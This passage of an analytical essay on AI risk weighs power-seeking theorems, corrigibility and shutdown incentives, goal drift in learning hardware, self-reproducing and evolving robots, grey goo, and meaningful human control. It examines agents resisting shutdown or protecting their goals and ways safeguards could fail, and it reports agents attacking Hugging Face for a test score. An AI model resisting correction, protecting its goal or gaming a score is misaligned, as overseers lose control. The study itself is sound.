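Here *V\*(s)* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, *R(s)* is the reward for being in *s* already, *γ* is the discount factor, and the average *E* runs over possible reward functions. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the power of being shut down is 1/2, the average of one draw. The power of being able to stay in either of two states is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. (The probability in the small case was also 2/3, but that is a coincidence.)

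An action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal, because gaining power can delay a system in reaching its goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an environment where one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second action is optimal two times in three.

Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, but trained systems are rarely optimal. They expect the main conclusions to generalise. They also conjecture that agents concerned with the long run would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

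### What the count leaves out

Gallow also imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires, and asks what instrumental rationality alone would make it likely to do. He finds a bias towards leaving less to chance, preserving its desires, and making choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or any of the other means on Bostrom's list.

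This is consistent with the two-in-three result, as a change to the small case shows. Suppose that once the agent has avoided shutdown, a coin flip decides which of the two outcomes it gets. Avoiding shutdown is then worth the average of *X₂* and *X₃*. If the values come from a symmetric distribution, that average is as likely to fall below *X₁* as above it, so the probability that the agent prefers to avoid shutdown drops from two thirds to one half. Survival had an advantage in the original case only because the agent could choose between outcomes afterward, so a machine that expected to have no later choices would not have this reason to stay switched on.

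Gallow also distinguishes what is useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his goals, but he doesn't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Likewise, a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would act irrationally if it stopped to acquire resources first.

Thorstad raised five challenges to theorems of this kind in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He develops the criticism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He gives the example that money would help him, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's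 welfare and the rule of law. He argues that the theorems bear mostly on whether an agent would resist shutdown, and little on whether it would want to take over.

In his most inventive objection, he imagines Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. In the small case, Dreamland replaces the single shutdown outcome with, say, ten kinds of sheep-counting. Ten of the twelve outcomes are then harmless, so by the same reasoning the agent should enter Dreamland 83 per cent of the time. Either people can make most agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would regard the ten kinds of sheep-counting as much the same. If it would, the number of states is weak evidence of what the agent will do, both here and in the original argument.

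Thorstad also doubts that reshuffling an agent's values shows how the agent could easily have turned out. In his example, he assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping these values would make him prefer robbing her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of reshufflings that would make him a criminal, but it doesn't make him any more likely to be one.

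Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They agree that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so nobody should treat all reshufflings as equally likely. But they reply that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. In an online discussion, Jannes Elstner accepts that Turner's theorems are about a collection of possible agents, not any particular one, but points to later work by Victoria Krakovna that extends the theorems towards individual trained agents. Thorstad expects many of his objections to apply to such extensions too.

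Thorstad is more optimistic about training than the theorems' defenders are. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up its trials. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can give the right answer in conversation and do something else during a task. In July 2026, a month after Thorstad's paper, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of a test score. But those agents were not trying to take over anything, so the incident does not support the catastrophic claim that he disputes. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to his side on that point, observing that states seek power without obliterating every competitor.

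The fourth premise is much weaker than the claim Thorstad attacks. It requires only that a planning system with a wrong goal would resist correction, which the system could do without seeking to rule. The theorems' restriction to shutdown is therefore not a problem here, but the objections to counting still apply, so we can infer little from the theorems about any particular machine. Everitt and colleagues' result is a better basis for the premise, because it concerns a single agent with a single goal and gives the conditions under which that agent would protect its goal. Gallow's analysis also supports the premise, since goal preservation is the only item on Bostrom's list that he confirms.

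### Why accepting correction is hard to specify

Researchers call a system corrigible if it does not interfere when its makers try to stop it, retrain it or change its goal. Everitt and colleagues list a lack of corrigibility as the first problem with realistic agents.

The natural remedy is to reward the system for cooperating, but the size of the reward has to be exactly right. Suppose the lamp-seeking machine expects a total reward of 8 if it keeps running and nothing if people switch it off. The engineers then add a reward for being off. If they set it at 5, the machine still gains 3 by blocking the switch. If they set it at 10, the machine gains 2 by being switched off, and it might misbehave to make people do so. Only a reward of exactly 8 gives it no reason to prefer either outcome. But 8 is the machine's own estimate of its future reward, which changes whenever its battery runs down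 or someone moves the furniture, so the engineers have to keep adjusting the reward for being off.

Exact indifference to shutdown is also less than people want, because an indifferent machine has no reason to block its off switch but also no reason to repair a broken one or make sure that its next version has one. One participant in the discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* believes that people have tried and so far failed to find a satisfactory formal description of an agent that doesn't mind shutdown or changes to its goals. Even a perfect description would leave open whose corrections the machine should accept, since a machine that accepts corrections from anyone would accept them from a thief.

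Another approach is to leave the goal unfinished and let the system learn it from people. Everitt and colleagues warn that this can fail for the same reason. If the utility function changes as the agent learns, a realistic agent will evaluate those future changes by its current function, count them as losses, and have an incentive to modify itself so that it no longer learns. It may also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers utility in the short run.

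An ignorant agent avoids this trouble because it does not consider what a change to its goal would do, so its makers can rewrite its utility function without resistance. For the same reason, it is vulnerable to modifying itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues count even a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer as a case of self-modification.

### How a learning device drifts

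*Self-evolving Embodied AI* (Feng, Wang and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes adaptive machines, which adjust their behaviour within a fixed design, from self-evolving ones, which would also revise their memory, their tasks, the architecture of their models and eventually their own bodies. The paper names goal drift as a main obstacle to letting a machine switch or invent its own tasks, because engineers lack stable constraints on when it should do so. A self-evolving machine would also revise the criteria it uses to evaluate itself. This makes drift harder to notice, because the machine's evaluations will not show a decline in performance if its standards have fallen too.

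These are plans, and Feng and colleagues say that no existing system combines all the parts. They add that most changes of body so far only rearrange existing modules. Kriuk (2026) uses a different standard in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, calling a system adaptive to the extent that it performs well across varied tasks without settings that people have to tune. In his scheme, systems form goals only at a further stage, general intelligence. By his standard for adaptiveness, the Pennsylvania resistor networks are barely adaptive, because people choose the learning rate, the size of the nudge and the target. Kriuk accepts that nobody has yet built a system with no such settings.

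A device with a fixed body and a fixed learning rule can drift just by continuing to learn, even if it does not choose its own tasks.

One cause is forgetting. Suppose engineers have trained the previous section's circuit, in which three resistors join the output to the corner sensor, the light sensor and 0 V, to give 0.5 V when the machine is in a dark corner. The conductances are 2, 1 and 1. The engineers then switch the lamp on and train the circuit, in small steps, to give 0.6 V in a lit corner. The contrastive rule takes the conductances to about 1.71, 0.71 and 1.61. The lit corner now gives 0.6 V, but the dark corner gives only about 0.42 V. Conductances of 1.25, 0.25 and 1 would give both intended voltages exactly, but the circuit lost the first because the second round of training didn't include the dark corner.

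When a machine forgets something it learned earlier, it usually just gets worse at its job. Forgetting becomes a control problem when the machine loses a limit on how it may do the job. For example, a robot that learned to stop for people, then spent a year in an empty warehouse learning to move faster, might still be good at reaching shelves but no longer stop for people.

Small adjustments can also add up. If a setting grows by 1 per cent at each of a hundred updates, it ends at 2.7 times its original value, but an engineer who compares each version only with the one before will never see a change of more than 1 per cent. Random adjustments are less worrying because they mostly cancel. After a hundred equal steps in random directions, a setting is typically only about ten steps from where it began. The Pennsylvania group's transistor network had a bias, which accumulated and pushed many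 of its gate voltages to their limits. Engineers could detect such a change by comparing the machine with its original version, but they have no record of that version for a nanowire network because nobody can read the state of its junctions individually.

Drift can also come from the machine's own actions, because what it does affects what it learns next. Suppose the wheeled machine can take a left-hand route that earns 0.5 on average or a right-hand route that earns 0.6. The first time it goes right, somebody's foot is in the way and it earns 0.2. If it always takes the route with the higher score so far, it will go left from then on and never learn that the right-hand route is better. Dillavou and Mishra's simulated network guarded against this by sometimes acting at random. But random actions can cause problems in a machine that works among people, and its owners may well turn them off.

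Drift makes correction less effective because people's knowledge of the machine goes out of date. A test result describes the machine as it was on the day of the test, and later learning may gradually overwrite a repair. But a drifting machine does nothing to prevent the next test or repair, so drift is the milder of the two dangers as long as people keep making the effort to check and correct the machine.

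### Which danger fits a resistor network

Drift is the danger that applies to a resistor network, because the network has no model of itself and cannot compare a future in which it has changed with one in which it hasn't. In Everitt and colleagues' framework, its learning does not count as self-modification. They say that a program which updates its behaviour by Q-learning, the method that Dillavou and Mishra adapted, is still following a single policy, because the way it responds to experience stays the same. The same reasoning applies to the contrastive rule, which stays fixed while it changes every resistor.

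A reward-driven network might still learn by trial and error to avoid being switched off. Suppose people often switch the wheeled machine off just before it reaches the corner and carry it back to the start. If the machine can sense people approaching, its scores for driving towards them will fall, and it may learn to steer around anyone who comes near. It can learn this habit only from shutdowns that people reverse, because in Dillavou and Mishra's method the network updates a score only after it senses the state that follows. No state follows a permanent shutdown, so the network cannot learn from one. A machine has a reason to avoid a shutdown it has never experienced only if it can predict what will happen.

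Engineers would have to add several things before the network could protect its goal in Omohundro's sense. It would need a model that predicts the results of its actions, including what retraining does to its own goal, and it would have to evaluate those results by its current goal. It would also need some influence over its own training, perhaps through the switch that turns learning on and off. Finally, it would have to give weight to distant rewards. Dillavou and Mishra's method halves the value of a reward with every step of delay, so a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of an immediate one, and later rewards would rarely justify resisting the engineers now.

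Some of these parts already exist in software. Feng and colleagues describe self-evolving agents built on language models, which revise their own prompts, memories and tools, though the agents' designers usually treat the body as fixed. If a machine used such an agent as the planner for hardware that keeps learning, the hardware might drift to a goal that nobody chose, and the planner would then have a reason to defend that goal.

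## Machines that reproduce and evolve

The fifth premise is that a system can act on a large enough scale to do serious harm. A single wheeled machine with the wrong goal might knock somebody over, but one person could then carry it out of the room. If the machine could build more machines, the damage could grow with their number. If the copies also differed and some multiplied faster than others, the population could change in a direction that no engineer had chosen and that was not the goal of any machine.

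### Breeding robots

Engineers have long used artificial evolution, the method behind Thompson's tone detector, to design robots, but mostly in simulation. *Evolution of Things* (Eiben, Ferreira and colleagues, 2011) proposed moving the process out of the computer and into physical objects, which would reproduce and compete at their own pace, with no central program to start each generation. The population could then grow or shrink without anybody deciding it.

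Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, explain how engineers could do this with robots:

1. Each robot has a genotype, a digital file that specifies its body and the software that controls it.
2. To create an offspring, a computer changes one parent's file at random or mixes the files of two parents.
3. A 3D printer makes the body parts, and a robot arm attaches ready-made processors, batteries, sensors and motors.
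4. The new robot tries its task in the real world and receives a score.
5. Robots with higher scores have a better chance of becoming parents.

A newly built robot may also need to learn how to use its body, because mixing two files can produce a body that the inherited controller doesn't suit. Lan, van Hooft and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Locomotion Skills in Evolvable Robots*, trained a "spider", a "gecko" and a "baby" that combined the two. A learning program ran up to 1,500 one-minute trials for each robot in simulation, which took about an hour. The same training would have taken several days on the real robots. All three robots could then walk to a target and follow a moving one.

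Eiben and colleagues call this approach second-order engineering, because people design the process that designs the robots. The engineers choose the file format, the ways the file can mutate and the scoring rule, but not the robot itself. Thompson did the same with a chip when he picked the tones and the scoring rule and let evolution find a circuit. Unlike a circuit on a chip, evolved robots can move around. Eiben and colleagues point out that evolution produces many failures along with its successes, so it would create many arbitrary robots, some of them possibly harmful. Large evolutionary changes are also hard to foresee because they tend to come from existing features taking on new uses.

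### Multiplication, maladaptation and domination

The 2021 paper describes three risks. One is multiplication, in which robots reproduce so quickly that they use up space, energy or raw materials. A single locust is harmless, but a swarm can strip crops from a large area and cause a famine. Robots could do damage in the same way.

Maladaptation means that selection for a task favours harmful ways of doing it. Robots that need building materials might take the stones from people's houses or cut up car tyres for the rubber. In extreme cases they might injure people who get in their way. Such side effects don't influence selection unless somebody includes them in the score, so maladaptation is another case of reward hacking, in this case by a population over many generations.

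Domination means that robots surpass people in intellect, strength or emotional steadiness, and gradually arrange human life as a parent arranges a child's. People would lose some autonomy, even if nobody was physically hurt. This resembles people's growing dependence on machines in Butler's *Erewhon*. It is the most speculative of these risks because it requires robots to be better than people at something, which a plague or a bad habit does not.

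Eiben and colleagues argue that animal-level intelligence could be enough for significant harm. They note that many people dismiss the danger of superintelligent software because they find superintelligence implausible, and reply that evolving robots would not need it to do such harm. The robots would have bodies, and they might cooperate, as ants and wasps do, to achieve what none could alone.

This is plausible up to a point, and Hossaini's example of robots about as intelligent as a slime mould relies on the same idea. But locusts are dangerous because they can turn leaves into more locusts. A robot that depends on a factory for its motors can't multiply in a similar way, however well it cooperates. The danger described here would require less machine intelligence than the usual fears about AI assume, but much more capable manufacturing.

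### A trait nobody chose

Selection can also spread a trait that nobody rewards. Suppose a country has a million cleaning robots that build their own offspring. Nearly all belong to a variant that multiplies by 1.05 in each generation, so that 100 robots leave 105. One robot has a mutation that makes it spend slightly less time cleaning and slightly more time collecting parts, and its line multiplies by 1.10. The numbers are invented. After *t* generations, the ratio of the new variant to the old one is

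(1 / 999,999) × (1.10 / 1.05)^t

and the two are level when

t = ln(999,999) / ln(1.10 / 1.05) ≈ 297

| Generation | New variant's share of the population |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 99 | 0.01% |
| 198 | 1% |
| 297 | 50% |
| 396 | 99% |

The ratio of the new variant to the rest of the population grows about a hundredfold every 99 generations. If a generation takes a week, the variant stays below 1 per cent of the population for nearly four years, then reaches half less than two years later. Someone who inspects a few hundred robots a year would probably miss it for most of that time. The variant can spread without any robot having a goal of multiplying or detecting that its own line is growing.

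The calculation depends on three assumptions: the difference is heritable, people don't choose which robots reproduce, and nobody culls the new variant. A robot that collects more parts because of a worn gear doesn't count unless its offspring have the same worn gear. If owners picked the parents by how clean their floors were, the new variant would die out.

It also ignores shortages, which would stop the growth long before generation 297, when there would otherwise be about two trillion robots of each variant. If shortages cut both variants by the same proportion, the ratio between them would still change as the table shows.

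People can also select robots unintentionally. Eiben and colleagues suggest that robots might evolve big eyes or endearing sounds because people give such robots extra energy or hesitate to switch them off. Van Hateren's argument that an assigned goal would turn into reproduction relies on the same unintentional selection.

### What people have built

*Efficient automatic design of robots* (2023) reports that evolving physical robots directly takes hundreds of trials. Because this is slow, most researchers evolve robots in simulation and build only the best. *Toward Growing Robots* describes an early example by Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack, in which a computer evolved a robot's body and controller and a 3D printer made the parts, but people still had to assemble them and add the motors. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a leading recent study, which evolved bodies together with learned control,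 took place only in simulation, so it does not show that working robots can redesign their own hardware.

*Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, by Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015), is an exception. The team used a robot arm as a "mother". The arm picked up motorised cubes and plain wooden ones, joined them with hot glue and carried the finished robot to a test area, where a camera measured how fast it moved. Each robot's genotype had one to five genes, and each gene specified how the arm should add one cube. The team ran the process five times, with ten generations of ten robots in each run, making 500 robots in all.

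Speed rose by more than 40 per cent in every run. In one run, the average speed of the three fastest robots went from 2.8 to 6.7 centimetres a second. About 96 per cent of the builds succeeded. Afterwards people took each robot apart and cleaned off the glue, and in the last run a person also had to steady robots that would have toppled during construction. This was evolution in hardware, with inheritance, variation and selection. But the robots could not build anything, and the mother arm never changed, so the population stayed at ten.

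The Autonomous Robot Evolution project aimed to go from genotype to working robot without human help. *Practical hardware for evolvable robots* (Angus, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) describes how a robot arm put a processor and battery into a printed plastic skeleton, then clipped on ready-made wheels, sensors and joints and plugged in their cables. The assembly worked, but the bodies were first evolved in simulation, and the hardware allowed only a small part of what the simulation could produce. A robot could have at most eight parts plugged into its central unit, and no limb could have more than two joints, because too many motors drawing current at once could lower the voltage to the electronics enough to make the robot fail.

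Discarding designs that nobody could build also cut off whole lines of descent, and many of the remaining robots were flat rings with parts around the edge. One did evolve a wedge-shaped body that slid around obstacles without sensing them. Angus and colleagues present the work as lessons learned, not as a system for others to copy. Their experience qualifies the warning that evolution is unpredictable. A physical factory can make only certain things, and anyone who knows its limits can rule out most of the designs a simulation might produce.

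Other machines can copy or extend themselves, but they don't evolve. In *Self-reproducing machines* (2005), Zykov and colleagues described Molecubes, motorised cubes that swivel and grip each other with electromagnets. A tower of four cubes took more cubes from fixed feeding points and assembled them into a second tower in about two and a half minutes. Eiben and colleagues point out that the tower had no genotype and its copy was identical, so selection had no variation to act on.

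*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes robots made of magnetic bars called Truss Links, each 28 centimetres long when contracted. Six bars joined to form a tetrahedron, which then picked up a seventh as a walking stick and went 66.5 per cent faster down a slope. It went faster because it took quicker steps, though each covered less ground on average, and its speed varied a great deal. A person at a keyboard controlled the bars in every physical experiment. Over 37 attempts to fold the bars into a tetrahedron, Wyder and colleagues adjusted the test course, for instance by moving an obstacle that the bars leaned against, while the operator learned the controls. The first tetrahedron formed on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment. A finished robot also helped to lift another into shape, which worked in three of the last ten attempts. In simulation, bars moving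 at random formed the flat shape that precedes the tetrahedron in 44.3 per cent of 2,000 runs, but never the tetrahedron itself.

The newest example comes from *Robotic Budding* (2026), by Zhang, Liu and colleagues. Their robots consist of identical folding modules with magnets at the ends. An operator steered a three-module robot until it had collected three loose modules, which folded into a second robot and broke away. The operator then did the same with a five-module robot. Each demonstration succeeded once. The offspring could move, but Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested whether it can make another robot.

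Machines made of living material are more autonomous. Xenobots are clusters of frog cells that swim in a dish. *Mind the matter* describes how they gather loose stem cells into new clusters that look and move much like the originals. Kriegman and colleagues, who reported this in 2021, used a computer search to find a parent shape that kept the process going for up to four generations. But people supply the loose cells, and the parent doesn't pass its design on to the new clusters. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* explains that xenobots have the ordinary frog genome, which in normal surroundings produces a tadpole.

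So far, then, the machines with heritable variation can't reproduce themselves, and those that copy themselves have no heritable variation to speak of.

| System | Heritable design | Variation between generations | What does the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecubes (2005) | No | No | The robot, with cubes from fixed points |
| Cambridge robots (2015) | Yes | Yes | A separate arm, with people to clear up |
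| Autonomous Robot Evolution | Yes | Yes, mainly in simulation | A printer and a separate arm |
| Xenobots (2021) | Frog genome only | Incidental | The clusters, with cells that people supply |
| Truss Links | No | Operator's choice | The robot, under an operator's control |
| Budding robots (2026) | No | No | The robot, under an operator's control |

In 2011, Eiben and colleagues expected the first physically evolving systems "in the near future". The 2021 paper said that the first robots to reproduce and evolve autonomously, or semi-autonomously, would probably arrive within a decade, by about 2031. The Cambridge robots had already met that forecast if it only requires that a machine build the robots and that they evolve. None of these systems meets a stricter reading, in which the robots themselves must make varied offspring that can do the same. Five years remain, but the strict version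 doesn't look close, because the latest self-copying robots still need someone to steer them.

### Why imported parts cap growth

Every robot in the table that copied itself started with finished modules. Von Neumann made a similar allowance in his theory. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes his remark that "There is no question of producing matter out of nothing" and explains that he treated reproduction as assembling elements from a given stock. How impressive the result is depends on what the stock contains.

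Engineers measure this by closure, the share of its own parts and materials that a self-reproducing machine can make for itself. A tower of Molecubes has complete closure if a Molecube counts as raw material, but zero closure if the raw materials are metal ore, sand and oil, because it can't make a cube from them. In 2011 Eiben and colleagues called the self-replication of such basic elements unsolved, even in principle, because motors, gears and microelectronics are so complicated. Ten years later the other Eiben paper still reported no known 3D printer that could make a complete robot with its processor, battery, sensors and motors, though it predicted that the problem would be temporary.

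A high figure for closure can mislead, because the few parts a machine can't make may limit how fast it reproduces. Suppose a robot can make 99 per cent of its own weight from scrap, but each one needs a controller chip from a factory that ships 1,000 a month. Without that limit, a population that started with one robot and doubled every month would reach 16.8 million after two years. The chip supply limits it to about 24,000. By then growth is linear, and it stops when the factory stops shipping.

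Robots could take chips from other machines. *Robot Metabolism* deliberately treats other robots as a source of parts, and the tyre-cutting robots in the maladaptation example do something similar. But scavenging wouldn't remove this limit, because the robots could multiply only until they ran out of machines with suitable chips. They would also have to find those machines, open them and get the chips to work, and people would notice theft on that scale.

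Closure therefore weakens the claim that evolving robots could overrun people, at least for the foreseeable future. It weakens the fifth premise less, because large-scale harm doesn't require self-reproduction. An ordinary factory can make a million identical machines that all share one flaw, as in Schneier's class breaks. The difference is that the factory's owners can stop making more, unless software also controls the factory. That possibility belongs with the objections to focusing on hardware at all.

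### Grey goo

The most famous story about self-reproducing machines assumes that closure is complete. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined assemblers, machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including more assemblers. If one took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, there would be 36 doublings in ten hours, and

2^36 ≈ 68.7 billion

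assemblers at the end of them. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they didn't run out of chemicals first, as Drexler noted they would. If such machines could live on ordinary plants and animals, they might consume the biosphere. This became known as the grey goo problem.

The doubling arithmetic is correct, so critics attacked its assumptions. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that assemblers were impossible because their "fingers" would be too fat to place individual atoms and would stick to them. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes already position molecules precisely. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), Robert Freitas assumed for the sake of argument that assemblers could work, and calculated how much heat they would give off. Replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about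 4°C would take around 20 months to consume the biosphere, and faster ones would run hotter and be easier to detect. The scenario would still be dangerous, but people could have more time to respond than the two days implied by doubling alone.

Drexler later softened his position, arguing with Chris Phoenix in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that molecular manufacturing would not need free-living replicators. A desktop factory with its parts fixed in place would be simpler and more efficient. It would depend on prepared chemicals, power and outside instructions, so, like a printer, it could not escape into the wild. They argued that making grey goo would take a difficult and deliberate effort, and they worried more about people using advanced manufacturing to make weapons. Drexler also said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

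The retreat was about what engineers would have reason to build. Phoenix and Drexler argued that a manufacturer who makes a product able to feed itself, move around and reproduce gains little and loses control over it. They did not claim that a free-living replicator was physically impossible, and bacteria show that something of the sort can exist.

This is a good answer for factories, but it doesn't fully cover evolving robots. Eiben and colleagues want robots that can adapt in mines, on the seabed and on other planets without direct human supervision. Engineers would want robots in places with no deliveries to make as many of their own parts as possible. Someone would therefore have a reason to pursue both closure and evolution, although mostly where few people live. The lesson of grey goo is to ask who would benefit from adding each ability that machines lack before worrying about a machine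 that has them all.

### Machines that need a different world

Machinery would be self-sufficient if its mines, chip factories and robots maintained and replaced each other without people. Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who write about the risks of AI, argue that such machinery would eventually destroy the conditions people need to live. They call this substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the material that makes up the machinery.

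Landry and Ellen argue that the parts of such a system would differ slightly, and that the system would keep changing as it learned. Changes that helped the machinery last and spread would become more common, as with the cleaning robots. Metal and silicon do best in conditions unlike those that suit living things. Water and oxygen corrode metal, and making chips takes high temperatures and poisonous gases. Over time, selection would therefore favour machinery that made its surroundings more suitable for machines and less suitable for life. None of this requires a goal or a plan, and making the machinery friendly at the start wouldn't be enough, because the friendliness would also be subject to selection. They add that no control system could keep up, because it could detect and correct only a small part of what so much machinery does to its environment.

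One reply is that machines can copy their designs far more accurately than organisms copy their genes. A robot could check each new copy of its design file against a 64-bit checksum, a number calculated from the original. A randomly corrupted copy would pass this check about once in 18 billion billion times. With practically no heritable mutations, there would be little variation for selection to act on.

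Landry and Ellen could answer that machines also vary because they wear, learn and interact with their surroundings, not only because the file changes. But selection can only build on changes that reach the next generation, and much of this variation wouldn't. A bent arm isn't recorded in the file, and neither is what a nanowire network has learned, because nobody can read its junctions well enough to copy them. This makes self-changing hardware a poor candidate for evolution. Machines that passed on learned software would be better candidates, since their owners would want useful changes to spread and couldn't use a checksum to block only the harmful ones.

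People could also do the selecting. In the cleaning-robot example, suppose inspectors found and removed 5 per cent of the new variant in each generation, without touching the old one. The new variant's growth factor would fall from 1.10 to 1.045, slightly less than the old variant's 1.05, and it would never take over. Removing just over 9 per cent would make its numbers fall. The inspectors wouldn't have to catch every robot, but they would have to recognise the trait. That is easier with robots that neglect their cleaning than with factories that slowly make the air a little worse.

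These replies show that evolution in machinery can be suppressed, but not that it always would be. Human selection works only while people have the power to remove machines, and Landry and Ellen are describing machinery that no longer needs people. Such machinery would have to do its own checking. A planner that wanted to preserve its goal would have good reason to do so, and might limit changes in its copies more strictly than people would, but it would be protecting its own goal, whatever that was. As a rough precedent, animal bodies keep the evolution of their own cells in check for decades by correcting errors and killing cells that go wrong, yet they still get cancer. Landry and Ellen would need to show that self-sufficient machinery must control its evolution less well than bodies do, or that even rare failures would add up to an uninhabitable planet before anything corrected them.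 The pressure they describe is a reason not to build such machinery carelessly, but its strength relative to the correction is unknown.

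## Human control of hardware that keeps changing

The sixth premise is that human controls fail, so that nobody can stop, correct or direct the system when they have reason to. This looks plainly false for today's devices, because anyone can unplug a resistor network. But a switch only helps someone who knows when to use it, which is harder to judge when the hardware keeps changing. Some philosophers therefore think that human control requires more than the ability to switch a system off.

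### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human involvement. Many diplomats and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control before anyone had a detailed theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

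In their view, having a person "in the loop" is not enough. Someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on takes part in the process, but may lack both the information and the options to steer it. They propose two necessary conditions, adapted from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that its behavior would change to match if either were different. One of the paper's examples is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. Its answers were right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was not tracking the difference people cared about. The wheeled machine that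 steers by a lamp fails in the same way.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person in the chain of design and use understands the system well enough to be responsible for what it does. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car by the time it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. A pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system should check beforehand that it will let him do what he ought to do, and its designers should make that check possible. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) quotes a demanding version of the condition, which requires "relevant understanding and endorsing by some human person".

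Neither condition makes a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can still pursue bad goals if the people in charge have those goals.

### A device that keeps learning

Engineers can test whether a finished device tracks their reasons by varying its circumstances, for example by showing an image classifier a husky in the snow. A device that keeps learning can pass this test one week and fail it the next, so engineers also need to know whether it will still track those reasons after it has learned more.

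The Pennsylvania networks track their supervisor's target well, but a target of 0.6 V doesn't show why anyone wanted it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes proximal reasons, which concern a single action, from distal reasons, which are broader plans and values. A self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly and still fail to meet its owner's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, when a resistor network learns from a target voltage, only the supervisor knows the distal reason for that target.

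Tracing is easier for these networks than for nanowires because the engineers understand the learning rule, even if they can't say why a particular transistor ended up with a particular gate voltage. Nobody can vouch in the same way for a nanowire network after another month of use. Somebody could still understand it well enough to know that it is unpredictable and keep it away from anything it might damage. If they connected it to a forklift anyway, responsibility would trace back to them, as it does to the drunk driver. But the driver is responsible for a car he can no longer control, so tracing alone doesn't show that anyone can stop the machine.

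People also can't approve each change as it happens, because even the small transistor network adjusts all its settings continuously. Baum and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with software agents, such as one that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves every reply, she might as well not have the agent, and if she only reviews overall patterns, she may discover the harm too late. They recommend that she set rules, values and limits beforehand, including when the agent must hand a decision back to her, and that she later inspect the records and revise the limits.

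Feng and colleagues want comparable measures for machines that change their own bodies. Before the machine adopts a change, a verifier would check that the predicted risk stays below a limit and that the new hardware belongs to a set of safe configurations. The machine would log changes to its software and hardware, and could roll back to a safe configuration after a failure. In safety-critical work, a person would have to authorise changes to the machine's goals, models or body.

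Requiring permission for each change and keeping a record of the earlier state works for a robot that swaps one limb for another, because the swap is a separate event that somebody can examine and reverse. These controls are unsuitable for a nanowire network, which has no separate moment at which to ask for permission and no earlier record to restore.

### Safeguards for an evolving population

An evolving population of robots adds a further difficulty, because people have to control robots that do not exist yet. In 2021, Eiben and colleagues proposed several measures to deal with multiplication, maladaptation and domination.

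The simplest control is a central reproduction facility. If every new robot has to come out of one or a few buildings, people can count the robots, test each one before release and limit how many are made. A limit of 20 a day, for example, allows at most 7,300 new robots a year, however good the robots are at their work. This control depends on robots being unable to build each other anywhere else, which is true today because they can't make their own chips and motors. It also depends on everyone who breeds robots using such a facility, and on its owners keeping to the limit when demand rises. Eiben and colleagues also suggest controlling the supply of some ingredient that every robot needs. Robots that evolve on the seabed or another planet would need a facility there, and it would have to run without people on site.

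People could also try to predict the course of robot evolution by simulating it. Eiben and colleagues admit that simulating robot evolution in the real world is currently out of reach and may face fundamental limits. But they argue that forecasts of weather and epidemics are useful without being right in every detail, and that engineers can log a robot's sensor readings and internal processes much more fully than biologists can monitor an animal. The comparison with forecasting is fair for population size but weaker for traits that nobody has seen before. Weather forecasters already know that storms exist, whereas programmers can't simulate an effect they haven't thought of, as Layzell's evolved oscillators showed.

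A third measure is to build in certain values, such as having no wish to reproduce outside the facility. Inheritance can alter a value like any other feature, so Eiben and colleagues would check that each new robot still has it. This assumes that a reliable test for the value exists, and that engineers can hold some features fixed while others vary, which the researchers say will need new technology. Even a good test will miss some robots. If one new robot in 1,000 has lost the value and the test catches 99 per cent of those, a facility that makes 1,000 robots a day will release a faulty one about every hundred days. Inspectors could also examine each genotype before anyone builds the robot and delete the ones that fail, but they would need to know which features to look for.

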